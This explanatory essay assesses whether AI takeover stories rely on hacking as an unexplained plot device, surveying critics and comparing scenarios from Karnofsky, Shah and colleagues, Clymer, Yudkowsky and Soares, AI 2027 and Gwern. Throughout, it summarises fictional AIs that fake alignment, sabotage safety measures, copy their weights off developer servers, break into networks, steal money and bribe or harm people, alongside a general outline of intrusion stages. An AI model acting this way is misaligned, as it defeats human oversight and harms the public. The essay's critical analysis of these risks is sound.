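# The objection that AI takeover stories use hacking as a plot device

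## What is an AI takeover story, and what does hacking involve?

An AI takeover story is a step-by-step account of how AI systems might gain control that humans cannot take back. In many of these stories, the AI hacks into computer systems at a decisive moment. Critics call this a plot device, saying that the hack works because the story has to continue and that the author gives no target, duration or chance of failure. Judging that objection requires knowing what the stories are for and what hacking involves.

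Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) contains a short example. It says a large population of hostile AIs could do several things, including "thoroughly infiltrating computer systems worldwide", enough to disable or control most of the equipment that others own. The phrase appears twice in the essay, both times in a list that also includes weapons and military equipment.

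A story that says only that AIs hack into computer systems leaves out which systems they get into and whether the same method works on all of them. A dentist's appointment system and an army's radio network are both computer systems, but their owners guard them very differently. The story also leaves out how long the hacking takes, how many attempts fail, and what the defenders do after the first failure they notice. *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems* makes a similar complaint that discussions of AI cyberattacks tend to stay abstract. For comparison, it says that the most capable human hacking groups usually need tens to hundreds of skilled people working for months to years on one operation.

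### Takeover and misalignment

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not want it to have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual reasoning from misalignment to takeover. Suppose AI progress speeds up until AI systems can outsmart humans, and many of those systems pursue goals. If those goals conflict with human interests, a world under AI control would serve those goals better than one in which humans can correct the systems or switch them off. A capable system could therefore pretend to be aligned during training and gain power afterwards.

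Each step of that reasoning has its own literature and its own doubters, but the hacking objection doesn't depend on any of them, because it concerns the means of takeover. Karnofsky explicitly separates whether AIs would try to take over from whether they could. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could win. A reader can accept that advanced AI will probably be misaligned and still doubt that it could hack its way to power, or accept that it could and doubt that it will be misaligned.

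"Loss of control" is a related but broader term than "AI takeover". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) applies a school of safety engineering in which people have lost control of a system whenever it operates outside its safety limits, which includes many ordinary accidents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) instead distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust them or because competitors are doing the same. In the active kind, the systems behave in ways that bypass or oppose human oversight. Passive loss of control doesn't require hacking, so hacking appears almost entirely in stories of the active kind.

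A takeover, as defined here, means that humans cannot regain control. A blackout that engineers repair in a week is a disaster but not a takeover, whoever caused it. Karnofsky sets a higher bar with "defeat", by which he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The definition here does not require violence on that scale.

A takeover story is a hacking-centred scenario if its plot requires breaking into computer systems. Karnofsky has written both this kind of story and the other kind. When he imagines humans running hundreds of millions of AIs, infiltration is one of several options. His scenario with very few AIs begins with a single AI hacking into enough servers to copy itself, and it is hard to see how else it could begin.

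### Three uses of a takeover story

People tell takeover stories to show that a takeover is possible, to illustrate an abstract argument, or to forecast. How fully an author should explain the hacking depends on the story's purpose.

One workable route to takeover is enough to refute the claim that software without a body could never defeat humanity. Even a route with a one in ten thousand chance of working would do, because the dispute is over whether the chance is zero. But the route has to be complete, and every step in it has to be possible. If a story only has the AI "hack the military", the explanation of how is missing, and a reader who doubts it can be done has no reason yet to change their mind. A story therefore needs detail at the steps readers doubt and can be brief elsewhere.

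A takeover story meant only as an illustration can be wrong in every detail without weakening the argument behind it, provided that argument holds up without the story. But such a story adds no evidence, because a vivid description of collapsing networks makes the collapse easier to picture but no more likely. The discussion forum LessWrong, which hosts many takeover stories, describes them in its entry *AI Risk Concrete Stories* as a way to make abstract risks "more tangible and relatable". Karnofsky also treats the appendix to his essay as illustration, calling it "necessarily speculative" and a set of examples. He says his real concern is that a huge, coordinating population of AIs with human-level skills would threaten civilisation whatever methods it used.

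A forecast says what will happen, or how probable it is, and here the gaps do real damage. Suppose a plot has *n* steps, and let *p*₁ be the chance that the opening step succeeds, *p*₂ the chance that the next one does if the opening step has succeeded, and so on. The chance that events follow the whole plot is the product

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

With five steps at 80% each, *P* is about 33%. If one of the five is a break-in whose chance is really 10%, *P* falls to about 4%. An author who does not know whether the break-in's chance is closer to 80% or 10% cannot estimate *P* well, however carefully the other four steps were worked out. The chance of takeover by some route is higher than the chance of any single plot, which is why defenders of the argument often decline to name one. To estimate the chance of the break-in, a forecaster needs at least a kind of target, a length of time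 and a success rate, meaning the share of attempts of a stated kind, against stated targets, that reach a stated goal.

Each detail added to a takeover story makes it less probable, because there is one more way events could turn out differently. But specific details also allow others to check the story.

In practice, the uses overlap. The title of the first story on LessWrong's list, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, suggests both a forecast ("in 2 Years") and a possibility ("Might"). A complaint that a story names no target would be serious if the story were a forecast but almost irrelevant if it were an illustration.

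### The stages of an intrusion

In these stories, hacking means intrusion, which is entering a computer system without authorisation and acting inside it. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry on *intrusion*, also counts attempts to get in. This wider definition suits people who run alarm systems, but it blurs the point in dispute because a hundred failed attempts would count as a hundred intrusions. Keeping attempts and entries separate is clearer.

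At a hypothetical company, staff can reach the mail server from home. The payroll database is on the internal network, where only a few computers in the finance office can reach it. An intruder wants to redirect next month's salaries to a different bank account.

1. Choosing a target. The intruder learns that the company runs its own mail server, roughly what software is on it, and who works in finance.
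2. Finding a way in. The mail software may have a flaw that the company has not repaired, or an employee may give away a password.
3. Gaining a foothold, the first position inside the network. The intruder can now run a program on the mail server, and has to make sure of being able to return after somebody restarts the machine.
4. Gaining further rights. The program has only the limited permissions of the mail service, and the intruder needs those of an administrator.
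5. Moving to other machines. The mail server holds no salary data. The intruder has to work out how the internal network fits together, find the payroll database, and obtain a login that it accepts.
6. Staying undetected. Each of these actions leaves traces, and the company's technicians may be looking at them.
7. Achieving the goal. The intruder changes the account numbers. If a clerk compares the payments with last month's list, or the bank holds the transfer, the intruder has had the run of the network and gets nothing for it.

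The stages overlap and repeat more than the list suggests. The attacker has to stay undetected from the first contact to the end, and has to find a way in again with each move to a new machine. The last stage can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with computers.

The American non-profit MITRE keeps a widely used public catalogue of attacker behaviour, ATT&CK, which divides the same course more finely, into 15 goals. For example, it separates running malicious code from keeping the foothold, and collecting data from getting the data out. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the catalogue's April 2026 version split the single goal of evading defences into hiding and impairment. Hiding means making the intruder's actions look like normal behaviour, and impairment means breaking the tools that defenders use to see what is going on. In the payroll example, an intruder who works at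 hours when the finance office is busy is hiding. One who switches off the server's logs is impairing, though the sudden stop may itself attract attention.

The part of that release on company networks lists 222 techniques for reaching the 15 goals, so an intruder who fails with one can often try another. It also lists 697 detection strategies, because defenders use the catalogue too.

Karnofsky's phrase covers an enormous amount of work. To infiltrate systems worldwide, an intruder would have to go through some version of these stages in every network, each with its own layout, software and staff. A flaw in a program that thousands of companies use can give the intruder a way into thousands of networks at once, but this mostly helps with getting in. The intruder still has to work through each network's differences once inside.

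### Vulnerabilities, detection and eviction

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. NIST's *vulnerability* entry also includes weaknesses in security procedures, so a help desk's practice of resetting passwords for anyone who phones would count. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Knowing that a flaw exists without having a dependable way to use it is more common than fiction suggests.

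A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker of the system does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. NIST's *zero day attack* entry requires that the flaw be previously unknown, while VITA's *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, from the glossary of Virginia's state technology agency, also includes known flaws that have no available fix. Under either definition, the system's owner has no fix to install. If the invented company had not installed a fix that the maker of its mail software released last spring, the intruder would not need a zero-day. A zero-day in the mail software would not by itself get the intruder into the payroll database.

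To detect intruders, companies place sensors on their networks and collect logs from servers, firewalls and staff computers. IEEE's *Network intrusion* explains that further software then combines the alerts to reconstruct an attack from scattered events. Setting a lower threshold for reacting catches more attacks but also interrupts more legitimate work. Whether and how quickly an AI intruder would be noticed therefore depends largely on where the defenders have set that threshold and how unusual the AI's behaviour looks.

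Eviction is the removal of an intruder after detection. MITRE's *Evict* lists 19 techniques, including locking accounts, ending sessions, deleting files, wiping disks and shutting machines down. Eviction can fail if it is incomplete. If the company cleans its mail server but leaves the finance clerk's stolen password in use, the intruder may still have a way back. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025), an announcement from the US cybersecurity agency, describes the tool as a response to defenders' need for a clearer understanding of the steps that properly remove an adversary. An author who assumes that discovery ends an intrusion is therefore too optimistic about the defence, while a story that never mentions discovery omits the defenders' efforts to find and remove the intruder.

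### What hacking does in the plots

Hacking serves three main purposes in takeover stories. It lets the AI leave its developer's servers, so the developer can no longer switch it off. It gives the AI computing power or money through other people's machines or accounts. It also disables opponents, as in a vignette in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, where an AI disrupts power grids, communication networks and defence systems.

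Computing power matters in these stories because an AI can use it to run more copies of itself. Karnofsky illustrates this with figures based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or some 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each. A footnote describes the report's estimate as a bounding exercise rather than a literal prediction, and an AI with a handful of hacked servers could run far fewer copies. The calculation still shows why authors have their AIs go after servers first.

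The jobs demand very different things of the hacker. Leaving the developer's servers involves one organisation, whose systems the AI may know from working inside them, and whose staff have more reason than anyone to watch it. To get computing power, the AI can use almost any badly guarded machine. If it fails to break into nine companies, it can still use a tenth, as long as the failures don't give it away. To disable its opponents, the AI can't pick easy targets. It has to attack whatever they rely on, including systems that armed forces and power companies defend with some care, and it has to reach most of them at about the same time, because any opponent it misses can warn the others or strike back. Karnofsky's phrase "most others' equipment" describes this job.

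## What does the objection say, and who has made it?

To disable its opponents, an AI would have to break into many well-guarded systems at nearly the same time, and an author can write that it does so in half a sentence. The objection is that half a sentence isn't enough. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The plot of a hacking-centred scenario works only if the AI breaks into certain computer systems.
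2. The author gives no good reason to think that the AI could break into them.
3. A story supports the claim that AI takeover is possible, or likely, only if its author gives good reason to believe in every step the plot needs.

Conclusion: the story does not support the claim that AI takeover is possible or likely.

The objection is about the story, and takeover might still be likely, just as a theorem can be true when a proof of it is faulty. Some defenders say that a far more capable opponent would find some route to takeover. They can accept the whole objection and reply that their case never depended on the story. Others say that authors withhold details on purpose. They agree that the story leaves out the explanation but claim that one exists.

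Critics seldom write their argument out like this. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe that the press widely covers doubts about extinction from AI, but academic work rarely examines them rigorously. They lay out three popular objections as premises and conclusions, including the claim that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, but none of the three is about hacking. They also decline to attribute their reconstructions to particular people. Attributing the hacking objection to particular critics calls for similar caution, because most of those cited below wrote about other things a story can take for granted, such as an AI that redesigns itself, and applying their reasoning to hacking extends it.

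Critics who assert the second premise have at least four different faults in mind. Some say the story leaves out details, some that it makes the AI a master hacker by definition, some that nothing could ever count against it, and some that it reads like a film. Each complaint, if sound, would prove something different.

### Missing detail

The simplest complaint is that these stories don't specify what is hacked, how long it takes or how it might fail. *Stuxnet not Skynet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a good example of such a story. An AI that advises one organisation secretly hacks into its competitors, in China as well as the US, and installs copies of itself in their best AI systems. The post supports this step by comparing it to Stuxnet, the malicious program that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010.

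Stuxnet shows that hackers can secretly damage well-protected equipment. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), an essay on how AI might defeat humanity, points out that Stuxnet even reached machines with no internet connection by travelling on USB drives. But damaging a machine differs from installing a rival AI in a company's best system and keeping it there while the staff go on using that system. The copy also needs somewhere to run, and Nintil estimates that just loading the original GPT-3, a language model from 2020, takes about 350 gigabytes of memory. A doubtful reader would want to know which competitor the AI enters first, how long the copying takes, and what happens if somebody notices.

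The post then makes the hacking optional, because rival systems might all develop anti-human goals on their own. If that is right, the lack of detail about the hacking does little to weaken the story, since such a gap is a serious fault only when the plot depends on the break-in.

Authors leave other abilities undescribed too. Nintil observed in 2022 that researchers had written a lot about whether advanced AI would be misaligned but much less about how it would win, and that many simply pointed to nanotechnology, self-improvement or superhuman persuasion. Other critics have made the same complaint about AIs that speed up science, build new weapons or persuade whole populations. The complaint is stronger for weapons than for hacking, because weapons need factories, materials and tests. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about fifteen years to get from first design to large-scale production.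 An intruder can test an exploit on a private copy of the target's software and, if it fails, try again a minute later. Critics who expect hacking to be slow therefore need different evidence, starting with an answer to the engineer's question of what it would mean to hack a particular system.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), asks for numbers. His target is *AI 2027*, a dated story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a series of ever more capable AIs ends by replacing humanity. Marcus says that a serious analysis would have given a probability to each unlikely step, and he offers a calculation of his own. If the story needs eight things to happen, each has a 5% chance, and none makes another more likely, the chance of all eight is

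0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about one in 26 billion. Marcus calls 5% generous, but he gives no evidence for it, and the result depends almost entirely on it. With eight steps at 50% the chance is about 0.4%, and at 80% it is about 17%. The steps are unlikely to be independent either, since a company that has built one very capable AI is better placed to build the next. Marcus himself says that a late step would push back everything after it, and that delays the story without ending it. His calculation shows how much the missing numbers matter, but it doesn't supply them.

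If the complaint about detail is sound, the story is incomplete. That leaves the chance of a successful break-in unknown, which doesn't mean it is low. An author can fix the story by adding the missing details, though security researchers would usually also want a demonstration.

### Capability by definition

Some stories explain the AI's success only by saying that it is superintelligent. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski parodied this explanation in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). In the parody, the AI persuades people to connect it to the internet, "where it can hack its way into anything it likes". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised the talk ten years later, in June 2026.

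The words are Cegłowski's own. He is mocking the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By Cegłowski's account, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists hacking among six skills that an AI would have to master to take over the world. Such a list states what an AI would need. The reasoning goes wrong only when someone calls an AI superintelligent and assumes that it therefore has all six skills to whatever degree the plot needs.

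Superintelligence, as ordinarily defined, doesn't include the ability to hack into every system. *Takeover Not Required*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as its author's own view, describes superintelligence as AI that "substantially outstrips humans in all intellectual capacities". An AI that fits this description is a better hacker than any human, but it may still fail to get into some systems, because intelligence can't overcome every obstacle. Nintil gives the example of a perfectly balanced coin, whose next toss no AI can guess better than anybody else. A random 128-bit encryption key is equivalent to 128 such tosses, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. An intruder trying a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. It therefore has to get around the key, perhaps by stealing it from a careless employee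 or by finding a flaw in the program that uses it. Whether it can do so depends on the employee and the program as well as on the intruder.

In summarising the usual case for AI risk, Swoboda and colleagues move within a few sentences from better planning, memory and pattern recognition to an AI that could "exploit unknown vulnerabilities". They don't say how many such vulnerabilities there are or which systems have them, and they could hardly do so in a summary. But a reader may mistake the AI's generally superior abilities for evidence that it would succeed in hacking a particular system.

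The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, makes the same complaint about machines that improve themselves. He calls the assumption of a hyper-capable computer a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" that lets people avoid explaining how anyone would build one. He also says that coding models at the time struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. Unlike the charge of circular reasoning, this second claim could become false as models improve.

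Steven Pinker, a psychologist whom Nintil quotes, goes further and finds most descriptions of general intelligence either circular or mystical. Nintil answers that general intelligence makes sense as the ability to reach many different goals in a given environment, and adds that an AI in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest. Hacking ability also depends on the environment, since an intruder's success varies with the kind of system, the starting point and the time available.

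If a story relies on the definition, its argument is circular, because the AI's victory over the army's network is already one of its premises. This flaw in the argument doesn't rule out a real AI winning.

Defenders of these stories can reply that researchers can measure hacking ability instead of assuming it. They can give each new AI model a fixed set of hacking tasks, record how often it succeeds, and project the trend. If, for example, the best model succeeded at 10% of the tasks one year, 30% the next and 60% the year after, a forecaster would have a reason to expect nearly 100% soon that doesn't depend on the meaning of "superintelligent". But the projection covers only the kinds of task in the set. Success on every practice network is little evidence that a model could break into a military network with people defending it, unless the practice networks resembled one. No finite set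 of tests supports the claim that an AI could hack anything.

Cegłowski separately argues that intelligence often fails to bring control. His example is that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a cat carrier. The argument has some force when applied to persuasion, but it applies poorly to hacking, because a computer has no will to overcome. If a flaw lets an outsider run a program on it, the program runs. Elsewhere in the talk, Cegłowski complains that people can't even build a secure webcam. He uses this to cast doubt on whether anyone could build a safe superintelligence, but it also makes successful hacking by an AI more plausible.

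### Untestability

A story is untestable if its author can reconcile it with whatever happens. If no AI has attacked anybody, the author can say that it is waiting for a better moment. If somebody catches an AI trying to break in, the author can say that a cleverer one will succeed. If defenders search their networks and find nothing, the author can say that the AI has hidden well. Any one of these explanations could be true, but an author who is prepared to use all three makes the story untestable.

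No evidence can help it either, and the standard rule for revising beliefs shows why. For a story *H* and an observation *E*,

odds of *H* after *E* = odds of *H* before *E* × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*),

where P(*E* | *H*) is the chance of seeing *E* if the story is true, and P(*E* | not *H*) is the chance of seeing it if the story is false. If the story fits every possible observation exactly as well as its denial does, the fraction is always 1 and the odds never move. So this complaint, if sound, doesn't prove the story false. It proves that no report of AI hacking, however alarming, could count in the story's favour.

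Cegłowski comes close to this complaint when he compares AI risk to string theory and calls it "completely inaccessible to experiment". But he was speaking in 2016, and he adds "given our current technology". Later machines could make such experiments possible, but no machine would make a story testable if its author can fit it to every result.

Nintil objects to treating it as an axiom that the AI will find a way, because that leaves no reason to study how. The essay instead rules out new nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman persuasion, and grants the AI only speed, memory and skill at planning. Under these assumptions, Nintil expects that an AI could usefully copy itself only to large data centres, so good security at a handful of cloud companies might stop it. Reviewers disagreed, and one cited a simulation in which training a large model across eight cities on three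 continents was only about 3.5 times slower than usual. Nintil conceded that the conclusion could fail if engineers compressed models enough to run on small, poorly secured devices. Measurements of model size, network speed and cloud security bear on this disagreement.

Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international politics, makes a related complaint in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He thinks that stories about human-level and superhuman AI rest on contradictions and can therefore arrive at any ending, because in logic anything follows from a contradiction. If P and not-P are both true, then "P or Q" is true for any Q, because P is true. But P is also false, so Q must be true. His examples come from a book by Henry Kissinger and co-authors, which he reads as predicting both order and chaos, and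 both certainty and ignorance.

These are tensions more than contradictions, since AI could bring order to one country and chaos to another. Lindsay's examples are also not about break-ins. A scenario centred on hacking does contradict itself if any superintelligent AI can break into any system, yet one such AI keeps its own servers safe from another.

Authors can make part of a story testable by giving dates. When a co-creator of *AI 2027* moved its timetable back, Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, repeated his earlier verdict that it was fiction and not science. But a timetable can need revising only if the author has committed to dates, and an untestable story contains no such commitment. Still, a date for the arrival of superintelligence doesn't test whether the break-ins in the story would work, so the hacking can remain untestable even when the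 timetable is not.

### The form of fiction

*Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, a 2024 essay by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI, begins with *The Imitation Game*, a film about the codebreaker Alan Turing. In the film, Turing has an idea in a bar, races back to his machine, and breaks the German codes in under three minutes. In reality, Lee writes, codebreakers would have known the idea well, and Turing and his colleagues spent months refining their methods. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Lee thinks stories of AI doom share the film's faults, because in them one moment changes everything and one extraordinary individual acts while hardly anyone else does anything.

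The decisive moment Lee has in mind is when an AI begins to improve itself very fast. He mentions hacking only in passing, when he imagines a science chatbot that suggests breaking into someone else's data centre to speed up an experiment, and says there would be no reason to give it the power to do so. His point is about what people would permit, not how hard the break-in would be. Still, the scene in the bar closely fits the complaint about hacking, because an author whose AI takes down a power grid in a single sentence has also left out the months of work and the people on both sides.

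Other critics have compared *AI 2027* to fiction. Marcus says that its flourishes remind him of a thriller, and that it uses narrative technique where it ought to use forecasting. Bender and Hanna (2025), in *AGI*, an episode of their podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, describe it as an "elaborate science fiction scenario". Lindsay also calls it science fiction, and quotes a passage in which defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattack. The passage is weaker than a prediction because the officials are only asking a question, but it fits the pattern Lee objects to, in which one advantage settles a whole conflict.

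Lindsay suggests a motive for such stories. People who discuss cyber threats often exaggerate the threat of catastrophic warfare and give too little attention to espionage, which is more common but less dramatic. He thinks AI firms and defence contractors profit from similar fears about superintelligence. That is a good reason to check their claims, but it isn't evidence that the claims are false, since people can also profit from a true warning.

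A scenario's resemblance to fiction is not evidence that it is false. Lee finds it silly to dismiss a scenario as science fiction when self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago. But the resemblance does give readers a reason to distrust their own reaction. Marcus recalls that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that many people think a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. A gripping account of a cyberattack can likewise seem more probable than it is. If the objection is sound, readers should judge the story's probability on grounds other than its vividness.

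Authors are in an awkward position because some critics want more detail and others distrust vivid stories, though the details that would answer the first group are rarely vivid. For example, the software version on a target's mail server affects whether a break-in works, while a description of the President's worries makes the story more vivid but has no bearing on the break-in.

Lee also argues that a single move or actor seldom decides a large outcome, a claim that doesn't depend on films. He applies it to defence with an analogy to chess. A person playing against chess software loses, but a person with chess software of her own has much closer to a fair fight, and people facing a hostile AI would have AIs too. How well the analogy applies to hacking depends on whether the defenders' AI is as good as the attacker's and whether its owners let it act on their networks quickly enough.

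The rule about single moves also has exceptions in computing. In 2021, a flaw called Log4Shell left a large number of systems open to anyone who sent them one simple web request. According to Nintil, the sender got the same access as the server program, which should be enough for most malicious purposes, though not necessarily full control of the machine.

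## How much do the best-known stories say about their hacking?

Log4Shell also appears in Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story in which an AI looks for another flaw that can be exploited with a single web request. Gwern names the program with the flaw, the day the AI finds it, and the false user account it creates. Other takeover stories cover their hacking in half a sentence. Six points of comparison show the difference: what the target is, how the AI gets in, how long it takes, what chance of failure the author gives, what the defenders do, and what success brings.

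Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the oldest of the well-known works. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* summarises Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers", which include hacking, before giving Karnofsky's own scenarios. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a research paper on AI systems that learn the wrong goal, contains a five-paragraph story about a "superhuman hacker".

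The other works date from 2025. Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) follows an AI called U3. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells the story of an AI called Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares that story with a retelling and quotes some of the book's passages. *AI 2027* has a supplement on hacking, Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), which gives many dates and probabilities.

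| Work | Target | Way in | Time | Chance of failure | Defenders | What success brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, in Karnofsky's summary | Human-built software across the world | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | The AI avoids any attempt they might detect and stop | Not in the summary |
| Karnofsky | Servers of the companies running the AIs, later systems worldwide | Security holes, which he thinks are widespread | None given | None given | They catch a few AIs but keep using the rest | A hidden base, then control of most others' equipment |
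| Shah and colleagues | "Other computing systems", then financial systems | Skill at programming | None given | None for the hacking | They don't notice | Illicit copies and billions of dollars |
| Gwern | A website, a cryptocurrency, a billion devices, drones, a supercomputer | A named flaw or technique for most targets | Hours or days for each | No figure | They respond late | Copies, money, computing power, the loss of a rival AI |
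| Clymer, in the abstract | The AI's own maker | Not in the abstract | Two years for the whole takeover | Not in the abstract | The AI sabotages their safety measures | Covert control, then copies abroad |
| Sable story, in the quoted passages | Galvanic, the AI's own maker | Not in the passages | Not in the passages | Not in the passages | Careless, as the authors admit | Control over a smaller model |
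| *AI 2027*, in Dean's forecast | AI companies and the AI's own data centre | Insiders, exploits, backdoors in code the AI wrote | Two months for stealing a model, none for the AI's escape | Given for six dates | They tighten security and use AIs to fix flaws | Unmonitored computers, copies outside, a slower rival |

### Hacking in a sentence or two

Bostrom's list, as Karnofsky summarises it, includes the ability to "hack into human-built software across the world" and the ability to plan so well that the AI never tries a takeover humans might detect and stop. An AI with both abilities would have no failed break-ins, because it would foresee the failure and wait. Anyone who reads the list as a description of a future AI is therefore assuming that defenders could not stop it.

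Karnofsky's own main scenario is more specific about where the hacking starts. Companies are running huge numbers of AIs on their servers, and the AIs find security holes in those servers. They then use a company's server farm as a base while appearing to work hard on its profitable projects, which he calls "fakery". Because they start inside the network, they don't need to break in from outside. Karnofsky supports the hacking claim with his general impression that reasonably competent people can find many security holes. A footnote adds a list of serious breaches, some quotations about cybersecurity and a cartoon, which he calls "not-exactly-rigorous" evidence. The list shows that well-guarded organisations are sometimes breached, but not how often attacks succeed, because it leaves out the ones that failed.

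In Karnofsky's scenario, companies occasionally catch an AI trying to steal, lie or exploit a vulnerability, but the world keeps using AI. He sets two conditions for AIs to take control of human weapons. They must greatly outnumber the people working in cybersecurity, and they must be able to coordinate with the AIs that are supposed to be helping those people. Timothy B. Lee's chess analogy fails under the second condition, because the defender's chess software would be helping the opponent. Karnofsky assumed at the outset that AIs would coordinate against humans, so the worldwide infiltration depends on that assumption at least as much as on hacking skill.

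Shah and colleagues tell a story about an AI that writes changes to computer programs, which human programmers accept by clicking "merge". The company wants useful changes, but the AI has learned to pursue clicks instead. Once it is confident that its overseers won't notice, it hacks into other computers to run copies of itself, and the copies hack into financial systems and steal billions of dollars. It uses the money to bribe people to click "merge", and it empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it.

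The story covers all the hacking in one sentence, and offers the AI's confidence that nobody will notice in place of an explanation. But the paper's evidence is about goals. In one of its experiments, a simulated agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties. The hacker story illustrates what the same fault might do in a far more capable system. Shah and colleagues call the story "quite implausible" as written, and say only that they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. That is fair for an illustration, but not knowing of an obstacle to hacking banks on this scale isn't evidence that an AI could do it.

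### Breaking into the AI's own maker

According to an AI-generated abstract of Clymer's story, an AI called U3 covertly takes control of its creators' infrastructure, sabotages their safety measures, and spreads to rival nations and to rogue networks that nobody oversees. It then fabricates intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, and releases engineered pathogens. Hacking frees U3 from its creators' control, and war and disease then defeat humanity. The scenario is hacking-centred because the later steps depend on that escape, but U3 never has to disable an army by hacking. The abstract omits how U3 breaks in, as any abstract that short would, so it can't be used to judge how well Clymer explains it.

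Sable also breaks into Galvanic, the company that made it. In a passage that AI in Context quotes, Galvanic is distilling Sable, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. Copies of Sable break in and replace the smaller model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, with weights they chose. AI in Context lists this use of other Sable versions as a difference between the book and the retelling, so the people who adapted the story evidently thought it didn't need this break-in.

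In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the plot as "especially slow and comprehensible" compared with other plausible ones. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and jumped from the opening of Chapter 7 to the events of Chapter 9. The slower version includes more steps for readers to follow and possibly doubt.

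The site's *Part II* page explains that Galvanic is fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable", but not careful enough, partly because that is realistic. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* calls this carelessness "one of the weakest points in the story". If an author adjusts the defenders to keep the plot interesting, the AI's success is little evidence of how hard it would be to break into a real company. However, the book doesn't present that success as a measurement. Astral Codex Ten's review notes the caveats that the story is just an example and that nobody can know for sure, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that nobody can predict the route.

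### Gwern's story

Gwern's story, by contrast, explains how the AI does almost everything. The AI, later called Clippy, starts as an overnight experiment at a company called MoogleBook, which lets it practise on live websites. It notices one with outdated code and uses SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a form meant for ordinary text so that the site runs them. It then copies its 50 terabytes of weights through this hole to a rented computer while the researcher who started the experiment is asleep. If the copying takes eight hours, the connection has to carry about 14 gigabits a second. MoogleBook has alarms for this, but they don't go off, and Gwern's only explanation is a joke about engineers who have forgotten how to count that low.

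The break-ins then follow the days of the week:

- On Friday Clippy finds an arithmetic flaw in a new cryptocurrency, creates coins out of nothing and sells them for several hundred million dollars. Traders work out the flaw on Saturday, after it has cashed out.
- On Sunday it finds a bug in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers and many household gadgets, and takes over about a billion devices.
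- On Monday it hijacks drones through their online control services and uses them in an attack that destroys a supercomputer at a national laboratory, where a rival AI has started to raise the alarm.
- On Tuesday it reaches a secret supercomputer through the computers of an air-conditioning repairman and a dairy-herd management service.

The defenders do respond. The rival AI tells its managers to shut things down, but they lack the authority and start a second check instead. By Wednesday someone has taken apart the program on an infected device, and on Thursday large parts of the internet go offline under old emergency plans. Gwern explains some of the delay, for example by having Clippy pick fights on social media with the security researchers studying it and get some of them fired. Still, every response comes just too late, and the story would be no less realistic if one or two came early.

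Nor does Gwern give a chance of failure for any break-in. The nearest thing is a remark about computing power, which Clippy uses to search source code for flaws. Ten times as much, Gwern suggests, buys something like 200 Elo points, the unit in which chess players are rated. A player with a lead of *d* points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

so a lead of 200 points turns an even match into about 76%. Clippy has increased its computing power more than a hundredfold by then, which would mean at least 400 points, or 91%. But a chess player always has an opponent to beat, while a search for a flaw can fail because the program doesn't contain one of the kind the searcher needs. The formula says nothing about how many such flaws exist.

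The detail also decreases as the targets get harder. Gwern names the technique used against a badly written website and gives the account name on hijacked gadgets. Within a month, the world's remaining nuclear missiles launch, and the only preparation for this is a passage about things people are not supposed to do, such as leaving nuclear arsenals open to cyberattack.

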